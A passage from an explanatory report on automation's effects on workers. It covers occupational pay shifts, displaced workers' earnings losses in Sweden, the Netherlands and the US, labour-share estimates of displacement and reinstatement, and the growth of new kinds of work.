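| Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 (+39%) | $12.43 (−13%) |

In MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*, Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example of the second pattern. Satellite navigation made knowledge of local streets less valuable, so more people could drive taxis, and pay fell.

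Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent, but average pay across all workers in the data also rose, by about 6 log points a decade, or roughly 25 percent over the whole period. Accounting clerks therefore gained only about 10 percent relative to the average. If hours per worker did not change, the total pay of all accounting clerks fell by about 5 percent, while the total for inventory clerks more than doubled.

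Autor and Thompson acknowledge a rival explanation for the loss of accounting jobs. Employers may have needed only a certain amount of clerks' work, so they hired fewer clerks when each could do more. The number of clerks would then have fallen even if plenty of people were qualified.

The size of the fall suggests that lower demand for accounting clerks' work was at least part of the reason. If the number of clerks had grown as fast as total employment, there would have been at least 2.4 million in 2018, more than twice the actual number. A shortage of qualified people would raise clerks' pay and so lead employers to hire fewer of them, but a relative pay rise of about 10 percent seems too small to make employers hire less than half as many. The model also predicts only that an occupation like this will shrink relative to others, whereas the number of accounting clerks' jobs fell by half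 a million.

The number of inventory clerks may also have grown for other reasons, such as large warehouses and shops hiring many people to count and shelve goods, whatever happened to the skilled part of the job. Definitions of the occupation also differ. The Bureau counts only 827,700 shipping, receiving and inventory clerks in 2025, and projects a fall of 7.6 percent by 2035. Autor and Thompson's group is much larger, so it probably includes other stockroom workers. Cedefop, the European Union's agency for vocational training, counts stock clerks and numerical clerks together as accounting clerks and reports a fairly stable share of employment. Combining the two groups in the American figures would similarly hide the loss of bookkeeping jobs, since their total rose by 20 percent.

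### Did the original clerks get a raise?

An accounting clerk aged 30 in 1980 was 68 in 2018, so the two pay figures describe almost entirely different people. Pay could have risen because employers paid experienced clerks more, or because they replaced clerks with better-educated ones. Autor and Thompson tried to separate these explanations for all occupations. Their results suggest that both played a part, but are too imprecise to show how much each contributed.

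The average pay of clerks in 2018 excludes those who had left the occupation, so a rise since 1980 is weak evidence that the clerks of 1980 gained.

### Software spending and accounting graduates

More recent evidence on accountants is less favourable than the popular story of the spreadsheet, in which they are the winners. Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter (2024) report in *Technological Investment and Accounting* that accounting majors fell from 22 percent of American business graduates in 1990 to 14 percent in 2021, while finance majors rose from 10 percent to 16 percent. The median accounting graduate earned about $5,000 a year less than the median finance graduate in 2009 and $17,000 less in 2021.

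Friedman and colleagues tested whether software was partly responsible by combining census survey data from 2009 to 2019 on 662,815 people with business degrees with government figures on each industry's software spending. They compared accounting and finance graduates with people with other business degrees. The table shows what happened when an industry's software spending rose by 11 percent, a typical year's growth. The pay figures are calculated from their estimates.

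| Degree | Change in number employed | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting | +0.8% | 0.0% |
| Other business subjects | +1.7% | +0.1%, but consistent with zero |
| Finance | +2.4% | +0.6% |

Jobs for accounting graduates still grew, but more slowly than jobs for finance graduates. Friedman and colleagues describe accountants' pay as weakly declining, though their main estimate is almost exactly zero. The evidence is clearer that accountants' pay fell relative to that of finance graduates. Within the same industry and year, 11 percent more software spending lowered accounting graduates' pay by about 0.5 percent relative to finance graduates' pay. This comparison removes the effect of an industry-wide boom, but not of a change that favours finance staff, such as a wave of mergers in industries that were also buying software.

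Averages for all accounting graduates hide larger differences between groups. For the same rise in software spending, pay fell by about 0.75 percent among the oldest quarter and rose by about 1.9 percent among those who also had a minor in computing, mathematics or engineering. Friedman and colleagues conclude that training in technology helps accountants benefit from software. This is plausible, but only 2 percent of accounting graduates had such a minor, and they may already have been unusually able or ambitious.

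The researchers also found that students respond to pay. When accounting graduates' pay in a state fell by 10 percent relative to finance graduates' pay, the number of students choosing accounting fell by about 5 percent relative to the number choosing finance three years later. The link was also clear after two years, but not after one, four or five. Differences in pay explained only about 3 percent of the variation in students' choices.

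### Licensing rules and the shortage of accountants

Many employers and professional bodies blame the decline on a shortage of accountants instead. To become a certified public accountant (CPA), who can sign audits of public companies, a candidate needs 150 semester hours of college courses, 30 more than a normal bachelor's degree. Long working hours and a dull image may also put students off. Fortune (2022) reports that the number of employed accountants and auditors fell by 17 percent between 2019 and 2021 while companies kept trying to hire them. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage*, the number of people taking the CPA exam is the lowest since 2006.

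Pay helps distinguish these explanations. If licensing rules kept people out while firms wanted as many accountants as before, firms would compete for the few available and pay would rise. If software reduced the need for accountants, pay would fall. Accounting graduates' pay fell relative to finance graduates' pay, which favours the software explanation.

Friedman and colleagues also compared people in the same state and year, who faced the same licensing rules, and got similar results. All but six states had adopted the 150-hour rule by 2009, so its introduction cannot easily explain what happened afterwards. The rule could still have deterred more people as other careers became more attractive. If pay in finance rises, for instance, a student gives up more earnings by studying an extra year to become an accountant.

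Both explanations may be right. Friedman and colleagues do not rule out a role for supply, and employers can report a shortage because they cannot find enough accountants at the pay they are willing to offer. The study's estimates of how software affected jobs and pay use data only up to 2019, when the number of accountants peaked in the figures Fortune cites, so they do not directly cover the sharp fall that followed.

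## What happened to the workers who were displaced

Average pay in an occupation can rise even when the workers displaced from it lose income, because occupational statistics count those who change jobs under their new occupation and record no pay for those without work. Suppose an office has ten clerks, five earning $30,000 a year and five earning $40,000. Software replaces the five lower-paid clerks, and three of them find shop jobs at $24,000 while the other two find no work. The average pay of the office's clerks rises from $35,000 to $40,000, but the average for the original ten falls to $27,200.

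### What average pay hides

Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023), in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, followed individual workers, including those who changed occupation, through US Social Security earnings records from 1978 to 2016, linked to a survey that asked about occupation and education. They used the language model GPT-4 to sort the tasks in each occupation into routine and nonroutine. To work out when new technology reached each kind of job, they compared descriptions of these tasks with the wording of breakthrough patents, meaning those that differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones.

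Kogan and colleagues called an industry's new technology labour-saving for an occupation if the industry's new patents resembled the occupation's routine tasks. They called it labour-augmenting if the patents resembled the occupation's nonroutine tasks, because it should then help people do their work. They compared the later earnings of workers with similar characteristics and past earnings but different exposure to the patents.

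Labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of people in exposed jobs much more than it reduced average pay in those jobs. Workers with and without degrees lost earnings, in both factories and services. More than half of the average loss came from people who changed employer and took a large pay cut at the same time, probably because they had lost their jobs.

With labour-augmenting technology, employers hired more people in the affected jobs and average pay hardly changed, but newcomers earned more while incumbents earned less. Incumbents lost less than they did with labour-saving technology, and the losses fell mostly on older and better-paid workers. Kogan and colleagues think these workers' skills were specific to the previous generation of equipment. For example, a payroll clerk might earn extra because only she understands the office's system, and lose that advantage when the office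 replaces it.

Patents show when a technology appeared but not whether a particular employer bought it. Inventors may also concentrate on jobs that are already in trouble or unusually expensive. To allow for this, the researchers predicted each industry's patents from earlier breakthroughs in other fields of technology, and got similar results. They also found that workers in the same industry whose own tasks the patents did not affect earned more when technology improved.

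### Swedish careers in shrinking occupations

Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, followed 877,324 Swedes from 1985, when they were employed and aged 25 to 36, until 2013. They counted a Swedish occupation as declining if employment in the matching American occupation fell by more than 25 percent between 1984 and 2016. The American categories were more detailed and separated typists, whose numbers fell sharply, from secretaries. About 13 percent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later declined, including typists, office telephone operators, machine fitters and seamstresses.

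Men in these occupations had scored about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation lower than other men in tests for military service. That could have reduced their earnings whatever happened to their occupations. But the difference in scores disappeared when Edin and colleagues compared people of the same sex, age, education, county and earnings in 1985. A second, stricter comparison also held constant the type of occupation and industry, past employment growth, and the growth the US government had forecast in 1986.

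| Outcome for people who started in a declining occupation | Compared with similar workers | Compared with similar workers in similar occupations and industries |
|---|---|---|
| Time in work, 1986–2013 | −6 months | −2 months |
| Total earnings, 1986–2013 | −5% | −2% |
| Chance of working in the same occupation in 2013 | −11 percentage points | −4.5 percentage points |
| Employment growth in the occupation | About −40 log points | About −20 log points |

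The stricter comparison gives smaller losses partly because it compares declining occupations with others that were doing nearly as badly, as the last row shows. In both comparisons, workers lost roughly 1 percent of their earnings for each extra 10 percent fall in their occupation's employment.

Edin and colleagues argue that the true losses were probably no larger than 2 to 5 percent, because new technology likely benefited workers in other occupations, which would widen the gap between them and workers in declining ones. But if displaced typists competed for related jobs, they could have reduced pay there too, and the estimate would then understate the loss. This problem seems fairly small, since leaving out occupational groups that contained both declining and other occupations raised the estimated loss to between 3 and 6 percent.

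Some occupations declined for reasons other than technology, so the researchers made two lists of occupations that particular technologies had replaced, one by hand and one from internet searches, without checking whether employment in them had fallen. People in occupations on the first list lost 5 to 7 percent of their earnings, and those on the second lost 1 to 3 percent, though the second estimate is imprecise.

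### Why the lowest-paid typists lost most

In Sweden, the workers who had earned least within their occupation lost much more than the average. The bottom third lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and 1.2 to 1.4 years of work. They also spent 63 more days unemployed, about a fifth more than usual.

A simple economic model predicts the opposite, that when demand for an occupation falls, the workers with the least to lose from leaving it should suffer least. Suppose a poor typist earns $10 an hour and an excellent one earns $20. Each chose typing because it paid more than working as a cashier, where the poor typist could earn $9 and the excellent one $12. If the demand for typing falls and both typists' pay drops by a fifth, to $8 and $16, the poor typist becomes a cashier and loses only $1 an hour, while the excellent typist keeps typing and loses $4.

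The model assumes that changing jobs costs nothing. Edin and colleagues get closer to the Swedish results by assuming that people who would be good at a new job find one faster. The excellent typist may then leave before her employer cuts jobs, while the poor typist stays until she loses her job and then searches for a long time. Among Swedish workers in declining occupations, the lowest and highest earners were more likely to leave than those in the middle. This is consistent with the explanation, although the evidence for the highest earners is weak.

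The American earnings records do not show the same pattern. Kogan and colleagues found that the loss from labour-saving technology was almost unrelated to how much people earned relative to others in similar jobs. The results might differ because Kogan and colleagues measured all degrees of exposure to new technology, whereas the Swedish study looked only at occupations that shrank a great deal, where employers had to choose more people to dismiss. Neither study tests this explanation.

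### Was it better to leave?

*Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* (Cortes, 2016) compares people who left routine jobs with people who stayed, using the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which has followed American families for decades. The extra pay in routine occupations fell significantly. Over the long run, wages grew faster for those who left than for those who stayed.

The wages of people who left routine work don't show whether leaving was good for the average clerk or machine operator. Cortes also found that ability strongly influenced who left and where they went, so those who moved up might have done well anyway. Wage comparisons also leave out people who have no wage. Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu (2016), in *Disappearing Routine Jobs*, found that the groups that moved out of routine work over 35 years also accounted for much of the growth in low-paid manual work and in the number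 of people without jobs.

In Edin and colleagues' study of Swedish records, people who stayed in their original occupation earned more over the 28 years than those who left. But among only those who still had a job in 2013, the people who had left earned more. Staying in a declining occupation was not significantly worse than leaving one in either comparison.

### Working at a firm that automates

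Although an occupation can shrink over decades, a firm may install a large automated system in a single year. In *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025) used these sudden investments to study Dutch workers between 2000 and 2016. Their data cover automation spending by private firms in every sector except finance. They tracked people who already worked at a firm before it made a large investment, and used differences in the timing of these investments to estimate what would have happened to those workers without one.

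Over the next five years, these workers lost an average of 9 percent of one year's earnings, because they worked fewer days. Older workers, those with a mid-level education and those at smaller firms lost more. Drafts of the study gave figures between 8 and 11 percent, so the estimate is fairly stable. *Automatic Reaction*, a draft by Bessen, Goos and colleagues, reports that hourly or daily pay changed little and that benefits replaced only part of the lost income.

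The 9 percent loss is an average over everyone at the firm, most of whom probably kept their jobs. In a firm with 100 workers, the total loss would be nine years' pay. If five people bore all of it, each would lose nearly two out of five years' pay.

Large investments in computers caused no such losses. This finding is compatible with the decline of office jobs, because most Dutch offices already had computers by 2000 and many of the investments must have replaced old machines, which takes no further tasks from clerks. The study also leaves out workers at competing firms, who may have lost jobs when the automating firm took their customers, as happened when French firms adopted robots.

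### After losing a job to technology

The Swedish and Dutch averages do not show what happens to people who lose their jobs. Pierfrancesco Mei and Jessica Rindels, economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, studied this group in April 2026. They used long-running government surveys of more than 20,000 Americans, one group born in the 1950s and 1960s and another in the 1980s (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the 'scarring' effects*). They identified the occupations in which technology had reduced employment most in each decade since 1980, then compared people who lost jobs in those occupations with people who lost jobs in others and people who never lost a job.

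Workers who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking took about a month longer to find work than other job losers, and their pay in the new job fell by over 3 percent more, after inflation. Many moved into more routine work that required less analysis and less contact with people, which left them exposed to the next round of automation. Over ten years, their earnings grew by nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who had never lost a job, and by 5 points less than those of other job losers. So about half of the 10-point gap comes from losing a job at all, and the rest from losing it in a shrinking occupation.

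People who took vocational or technical training within three years saw their wages grow by about two percentage points more over the decade, and they were 10 points less likely to become unemployed again. Some of this difference may arise because people with a clear plan for a new career are more likely to enrol.

### Comparing the sizes of the losses

| Study | Whose earnings it measures | Period | Loss |
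|---|---|---|---|
| Edin and colleagues, Sweden | Everyone who started in an occupation that later declined | 28 years | 2–5% of total earnings |
| Bessen and colleagues, Netherlands | Everyone already working at a firm that automated | 5 years | 9% of one year's earnings, or about 2% of the total |
| Mei and Rindels, United States | People who lost jobs in occupations that technology disrupted | 10 years | Nearly 10 points less growth than for people who never lost a job |

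The American figure differs from the other two mainly because everyone in the American group had lost a job, whereas the Swedish and Dutch groups include many people who kept working as before. The American figure also measures how far earnings had fallen behind by the end of the decade, not the total lost over those years.

Social insurance probably made a larger difference to what displaced people had to live on than to what they earned, so it may not explain why earnings losses were smaller in Europe. Sweden spends heavily on retraining, and people in declining occupations were between 9 and 27 percent more likely to enter a state programme. But the Swedish figures are for earnings before tax, which would leave out much of the help that the welfare state gave. Edin and colleagues' earlier estimates for the United States were similarly modest, though less precise.

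Speed seems to matter more. Both European studies compare their results with research on mass layoffs, in which a plant closes or dismisses many workers at once. Edin and colleagues found a smaller average loss than most of that research, and Bessen and colleagues write in their draft that automation displaced far fewer people and did so more gradually. When a plant closes, its workers all look for jobs in the same town at the same time, and local shops lose customers. A bookkeeper whose occupation shrinks by 2 percent a year has time to find another job before leaving the old one. The telephone operators who lost their jobs at a cutover had less time to do this.

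### Older workers

The studies disagree about whether older workers lose more. Bessen and colleagues found that they did. So did the Goldman economists, who estimated that younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much over ten years as others displaced by technology. Younger people changed occupation more readily and often moved into more analytical work. In the American patent study, though, labour-saving technology reduced the earnings of the youngest and oldest workers by similar amounts, and only labour-augmenting technology did more harm to older workers.

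Some of this disagreement may come from mixing up two risks. An older worker may be no more likely than a younger one to lose a job to a machine, but have more trouble finding the next one. Official figures for all laid-off Americans, whatever the cause, show a large gap in re-employment. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, gives the rates for people who lost a job between 2023 and 2025 after at least three years in it:

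| Age | Working again by January 2026 |
|---|---|
| 25–54 | 72.9% |
| 55–64 | 57.3% |
| 65 and over | 38.6% |

Some of the older people in the table wanted to retire, but others had little choice. The Next Web's *AI is ending older workers' careers early* points out that losing a job late in a career often leads to unplanned retirement. The two groups are hard to tell apart in the records.

In Sweden, people who were aged 37 to 48 in 1985 lost four to eight months of work if their occupation declined, about half of it because they retired slightly earlier. Those aged 49 to 60 lost less than the youngest group, but most of them reached retirement age before their occupations had shrunk much, so the smaller loss doesn't show that they adapted better.

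The younger group in the Goldman study was born in the 1980s, so nobody in it was much older than 45 by 2026. The study's evidence on people who lose a job near retirement can therefore come only from the older group, who faced the technologies of earlier decades.

### Retirement, unfilled vacancies and layoffs

Swedish employers, like those in Weinberg's 20 offices, could have made most of their cuts without layoffs. Only 29 percent of the Swedes in the main sample were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013, so on balance a little over 4 percent left each year. An occupation that shrinks by a quarter over 32 years loses less than 1 percent of its jobs a year, which employers could achieve by leaving about one in five vacancies unfilled. Even if the occupation halved, they would need to leave only about half unfilled.

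That arithmetic helps to explain why the average Swedish loss was so small. The study includes only people who already had jobs in 1985, so the average leaves out any young people who found fewer openings, as young people did in German factories with robots.

Unemployment accounted for about a third of the working time that Swedes in declining occupations lost, and state retraining accounted for a little under a tenth. The rest may have been early retirement, private study, or looking for work without claiming benefits.

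The faster an occupation shrinks, the less likely voluntary departures are to cover the job losses. In October 2026, Joseph Briggs of Goldman Sachs examined 25 American occupations that technology had hit especially hard, including proofreaders, file clerks, typists, bookkeepers and travel agents. Employment in them fell by about 25 percent on average in the five years after the technology arrived, according to 赵's Chinese-language report, *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*. Photo processors lost nearly 60 percent of their jobs. A fall of 25 percent in five years is about 5.6 percent a year. If people left at the Swedish rate, employers would still have too many staff even if they stopped hiring. Americans change jobs more often than that, but employers would have much less room to avoid layoffs than in a slow decline.

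Briggs found that increased departures contributed more to the fall than reduced hiring did. Annual hiring rates fell in 13 of the 25 occupations, by an average of 0.7 percentage points, while annual departure rates rose in 19, by an average of 3.8 points. Departures include people who quit as well as those whom employers dismissed, so these rates do not measure layoffs. For example, a travel agent who sees bookings moving online may quit before the agency closes.

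The state of the economy also affects how employers make the cuts. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the share of Americans in routine jobs stayed steady while the economy was growing and fell sharply in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. In Briggs's 25 occupations, each additional percentage point of national unemployment went with a further 4 percent fall in employment over five years, whereas a one-point rise normally reduces total employment by only about 1 percent.

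People who lose their jobs to technology during a recession also take longer to recover. In the April study, people displaced by technology spent longer out of work than other job losers and were more likely to leave the labour force, and a recession widened these gaps by about three weeks and five percentage points. In Sweden, the yearly losses in declining occupations were largest during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. Fewer people quit when jobs are scarce, so a firm that wants fewer clerks is more likely to dismiss them in a slump than in a boom, when it can wait for them to leave.

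## Whether the gains and losses add up to a net loss for labour

Studies of displaced workers measure those workers' losses but mostly leave out the gains to others, such as the programmers whom firms hired and the customers who paid lower prices. In the most detailed estimate of both sides, by economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, computerisation raised average US pay by about 6 percent between 1980 and 2016. In the same estimate, the labour share fell and some groups ended up with lower wages than they would otherwise have had.

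### What falling labour shares reveal

In 1891 the British economist David Schloss mocked the belief that there is only a fixed amount of work to do, which he called the "theory of the Lump of Labour". Economists have generally agreed with him. When workers produce more, people can afford to buy more, and workers are needed to make what they buy.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that demand for labour keeps pace with productivity only if the labour share stays constant. The share was constant for much of the twentieth century, but in the US it fell by roughly 10 percent between 2000 and 2020, or about half a percent a year. Average pay could still rise if output per worker grew faster than that.

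In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo used labour shares in about 60 industries to estimate how displacement and reinstatement had changed since 1947. When a machine takes over a task (displacement), money that used to go to wages goes to the machine's owner, and the industry's labour share falls. When new tasks appear for people (reinstatement), it rises. The share can also change because wages have risen relative to the cost of equipment, so they subtracted an estimate of that effect. They then counted a fall in an industry's adjusted share over five years as displacement and a rise as reinstatement.

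| Contribution to growth in total pay per head of population | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4% a year | +1.54% a year |
| Displacement effect | −0.48% a year | −0.70% a year |
| Reinstatement effect | +0.47% a year | +0.35% a year |
| Actual growth in pay per head | 2.5% a year | 1.33% a year |

(The rows do not quite add up because the table leaves out small effects, such as production moving between industries.)

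Displacement and reinstatement cancelled out in the first period, but displacement was twice as large as reinstatement in the second. Both rates are probably too low. If automation removes 8 percent of an industry's demand for labour while new tasks add 5 percent, the method records a displacement of 3 percent and no reinstatement. The difference between the two rates is more reliable.

A more serious weakness is that the method counts almost anything that lowers an industry's labour share as displacement. If a firm drives out its competitors and then raises prices without raising pay, for example, its labour share falls even though no machine has replaced anyone. But Acemoglu and Restrepo did find that the adjusted labour share fell more in industries with more robots and more routine work, which suggests that automation accounts for at least part of the change.

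Even taken at face value, the table does not show that labour became poorer. Pay per head kept growing after 1987, though its annual growth was 1.17 percentage points lower than before. Nearly three-quarters of that slowdown came from slower productivity growth, and the rest from displacement and weaker reinstatement. The productivity effect includes all new technology, such as better materials and new medicines, so the table cannot show whether automation alone raised or lowered total pay.

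### How many tasks each group lost

In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, ethnicity and birthplace. They estimated that automation of the routine tasks some groups did accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the changes since 1980 in how much the groups earn relative to each other.

Nobody recorded which tasks machines took from which people, so they had to infer it. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022), in the supplement to the article, give the formula. In words, a group's loss is the sum, over all industries, of

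(share of the group's pay earned in the industry) × (how much the group specialises in routine jobs there, relative to the average) × (percentage fall in the industry's labour share due to automation)

Suppose a group of workers earns 40 percent of its pay in car factories and the rest in restaurants, which have not automated. Automation has cut the car industry's labour share by 20 percent, and this group is one and a half times as concentrated in the industry's routine jobs as the average worker. The group has lost 12 percent of its tasks (0.4 × 1.5 × 20). A group of graduates that also earns 40 percent of its pay in car factories, but is half as concentrated in routine jobs as the average worker, has lost 4 percent.

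By this measure, the average American worker lost 15 percent of their 1980 tasks by 2016, according to Restrepo. Workers with no college education lost 25 percent, while graduates lost very little. When one group lost ten percentage points more of its tasks than another, its pay fell by about 17 percent relative to the other group's. The same groups had not been falling behind before the computer era.

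The estimated fall is larger than the 10 percent that Restrepo's simple wage formula would predict if people could not move into other groups' tasks. A model in which firms find it harder to replace one task with another can produce a larger effect. Or something else, such as imports, may have hurt the same groups in the same industries.

Men lost 17 percent of their tasks and women 10 percent, which is surprising given how many routine office jobs disappeared. The method may miss some office automation because it estimates automation from labour shares, which fell especially sharply in manufacturing. If software replaced typists in an industry whose labour share held steady, the measure would barely capture it.

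### Cheaper goods and average pay

Comparing wage growth between groups cannot show whether anyone became poorer. If automation makes goods cheaper for everybody, all groups benefit, but that shared benefit cancels out when researchers subtract one group's wage growth from another's. The 50 to 70 percent figure therefore concerns inequality. A group could fall far behind graduates and still be better off than it would have been without computers.

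Acemoglu and Restrepo added this benefit back using a model of the whole economy, assuming that machines did each task 30 percent more cheaply than people. On that assumption, automation raised output by 20 percent and the average inflation-adjusted wage by 6 percent between 1980 and 2016.

These figures allow a rough calculation for workers with no college education. If they could not have moved into other tasks, a 20 percent gain from cheaper production and a 25 percent loss of tasks would have lowered their wages by 5 percent. In practice, displaced workers compete for other work, and Restrepo estimates that this shifts about half of each group's loss onto others. If that half spreads evenly across all workers, those with no college education bear 12.5 points of their own loss and 7.5 points of the shared loss. The gain from cheaper production just offsets this total of 20 points.

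That is an average, and groups that lost more than a quarter of their tasks would still be worse off. Restrepo attributes about 80 percent of the real wage declines among American groups to automation. The model explains 48 percent of wage changes overall but leaves much of the growth at the top unexplained.

The gain in average pay deserves less confidence than the losses of particular groups, because the model's assumptions rule out a fall in the average wage. The size of the gain also depends on how much money machines are assumed to save. If they did each task only 15 percent more cheaply, average pay would rise by about 3 percent, and more groups would lose.

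On the other hand, official price statistics may not capture some of what consumers gained, such as the convenience of paying bills from home at midnight. These gains would have to be large to change the result for the worst-hit groups, and only gains from automation itself would count, since products can improve without replacing any workers.

### Work that did not exist in 1940

Employment in farming, textiles and mining collapsed, but the variety of work grew. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) use this history in *New Frontiers* to object to most research on automation, which treats the tasks people do as a fixed list that machines can only shorten.

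The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles to help classify people's answers, and adds a title once enough people report it. "Conference planner" entered the index in 1990 and "artificial intelligence specialist" in 2000. From these additions, *New Frontiers* estimates that most workers today are in kinds of work that have appeared since 1940.

That estimate may be too high. Researchers using the index usually assume that if ten of an occupation's 200 titles are new, 5 percent of its workers do new work. For their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues matched workers' written descriptions of their jobs to titles. They found that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had a title introduced since 1970, whereas the older method implies about a third. The overstatement is probably smaller for titles from the 1940s and 1950s, because people have had more time to move into those jobs, but the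 same check going back to 1940 could still find that only a minority of workers have new titles.

Even 18 percent is a lot of people. The written descriptions also give little sign that new work appears more slowly than it used to. In 1950, 7.2 percent of workers had titles introduced in the previous 20 years. At the same pace, the share over 50 years would be 18 percent. Autor and colleagues warn against reading too much into this comparison, since the number of people in new jobs does not grow in a straight line. Still, the comparison fits poorly with the slowdown in reinstatement that Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred from labour shares.

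Counting new job titles is an imperfect way to measure reinstatement. A new title may describe much the same work as an old one, and employers may find new uses for people in existing occupations. For example, when doctors hired stenographers after their city switched to dial telephones, the demand for labour rose but no new title was added to the index.

### What new work pays, and who gets it

People in new kinds of work earned 15.6 log points more than others in 2011–2023, mostly because new job titles are common in well-paid occupations. Among similar people in the same detailed occupation, industry and county, the premium was only 1.8 log points.

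| Kind of new work, 2011–2023 | Pay premium over similar workers (log points) |
|---|---|
| All new work | 1.8 |
| Linked to new technology, such as database administrator | 3.8 |
| Other new work, such as drama therapist | 1.0 |
| Title introduced 2000–2018 | 4.7 |
| Title introduced 1980–2000 | 1.6 |
| Title introduced 1970–1980 | −0.8 |

Autor and colleagues attribute the premium to scarce expertise. Few people can do a new job at first, so employers pay more, and the premium fades as others learn the job. The lower rows fit this explanation, but the newest jobs may be better ones that will keep paying more. The study also cannot fully rule out that abler people choose new work.

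New work can matter a lot for wages even when it carries only a small premium. If a hospital hires 50 people for a new kind of job, other employers in the town may have to raise pay to keep their staff. The new hires and the other employers' staff then both earn more, so comparing their pay misses most of the gain.

Most of the gains went to people other than those whom machines had displaced. Workers under 30 were the most likely to be in new work, and those aged 55 to 64 the least likely. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold a job with a new title than similar people who had only finished high school.

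New work has also moved away from the middle of the pay scale. In 1950, more than four in ten workers with new job titles were in factory production or clerical jobs. By 2011–2023, more than four in ten were professionals or managers. New work for people without a college degree is now more likely to be in health or personal services. The Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026) describes these jobs as typically worse paid and less specialised than the earlier factory and clerical jobs. Technology-linked new work, which carries the larger premium, fell from 46 percent of all new work in 1950 to 33 percent.

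The strongest evidence that the balance worsened comes from *New Frontiers*, by the same researchers. It separates patents that resemble an occupation's tasks, and so might automate them, from patents that complement what the occupation produces. Automating innovations reduced demand for an occupation, while complementary ones increased it and led to new job titles. Since about 1980 the harm from automation has grown, but *New Frontiers* finds no matching growth in the benefit from complementary innovations. Acemoglu and Restrepo reached a similar conclusion from labour shares, so it does not depend on one kind of data.

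New kinds of work can appear without new inventions. During the Second World War, the US government paid for large factories in some counties but not others. The counties that got factories had been no different in 1940, but by 1950 their share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher than in similar counties without them. The increase was modest compared with the national average of 7.2 percent, but it was about twice as large in manufacturing.

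### Patents and occupations since 1850

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, looked for the same forces over a much longer period. They used a language model to list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850. Like Kogan and colleagues, they measured exposure by how closely those tasks resembled new patents.

The table shows the effects of a one-standard-deviation rise in each measure. The figures come from NBER's *Technological Advance and Labor Demand* (2026), a summary of the study.

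| Measure | Change in employment growth over the next ten years (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Average exposure of an occupation's tasks | −11 to −13 |
| Concentration of that exposure in a few tasks | +6 to +7 |
| Patents relevant to the whole industry (from 1910) | +8 to +11 |

Workers fare better when automation is concentrated in a few of their tasks, because they can move their time to the tasks that machines leave alone. Suppose a clerk spends half the day filing and half advising customers. A machine that does all the filing frees the clerk to advise twice as many customers. If machines instead did half the filing and half the advising, they would save just as much time, but the clerk would face competition from them in both tasks.

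The industry figure reflects the productivity effect, though industries that are already growing may also attract inventors. Subtracting one row from another would not give a valid total for labour, because a standard deviation means something different in each row. The comparisons between occupations show only relative gains and losses, so they leave out any change that affected every occupation equally.

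Occupations with better-educated, better-paid and more female workforces consistently gained. Between 1910 and 2020, employment in the most educated occupations grew 3.1 percentage points a year faster than in the least educated, and exposure to technology explains about 35 percent of that gap. It also explains nearly half of the faster growth of occupations that employed many women. Low-paid service work grew 1.7 points a year faster than middle-skilled work, and technology explains about half of that difference.

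Clerical work gained jobs for much of this history. Technology for physical tasks reduced employment throughout the period, but technology for mental tasks went with job growth until about 1960 and with job losses afterwards. The typewriter came before that change and the office computer after it, so the early growth of office work was a poor guide to what came later. In every period, the losses fell more heavily on older workers than on newcomers, as they did among the telephone operators.

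### How one industry can add jobs and then shed them

Bessen's account of demand helps explain why the same kind of progress can create jobs in one generation and destroy them in the next. In a simple example, a product's only cost is labour at $10 an hour, and every few decades better machines halve the time it takes to make.

| Hours to make one | Price | Number sold | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
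| 16 | $160 | 10 | 160 |
| 8 | $80 | 40 | 320 |
| 4 | $40 | 90 | 360 |
| 2 | $20 | 110 | 220 |

Productivity doubles at every step. The amount of work first more than doubles, then falls by over a third, because each price cut raises sales by a smaller proportion than the one before. US cotton, steel and car production followed roughly this path.

The same reasoning applies to a popular argument about American factories. In *Automation Is Not What's Hurting Workers*, a brief for the conservative think tank the Manhattan Institute, Cass (2019) points out that factory productivity did not grow faster when employment collapsed after 2000, and that output grew more slowly instead. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

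| US manufacturing | Productivity growth a year | Output growth a year | Implied job growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1972 | 3.4% | 4.2% | +0.8% |
| 1972–2000 | 3.1% | 3.0% | −0.1% |
| 2000–2018 | 3.1% | 1.3% | −1.7% |

Cass calculates that factories would have employed six million more people in 2018 if output had kept growing at its earlier rate, and concludes that automation was not to blame. But someone could use the same figures to blame automation. For every 100 factory workers in 2000, there were about 73 in 2018. There would have been about 126 if output had grown as it did but productivity had not changed, so by this comparison productivity growth eliminated 53 jobs. If output had instead grown as fast as productivity, there would still have been 100 workers, a comparison that would attribute the loss of 27 jobs to slow output growth.

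Neither calculation shows a cause, because output and productivity affect each other. Without better machines, American goods would have cost more and factories would have sold fewer of them. Bessen's theory also predicts that automation will start to destroy jobs once demand stops responding to lower prices, even if automation doesn't speed up. Cass's figures show that demand for American factory output changed, but not whether customers already had enough goods or were buying imports instead.

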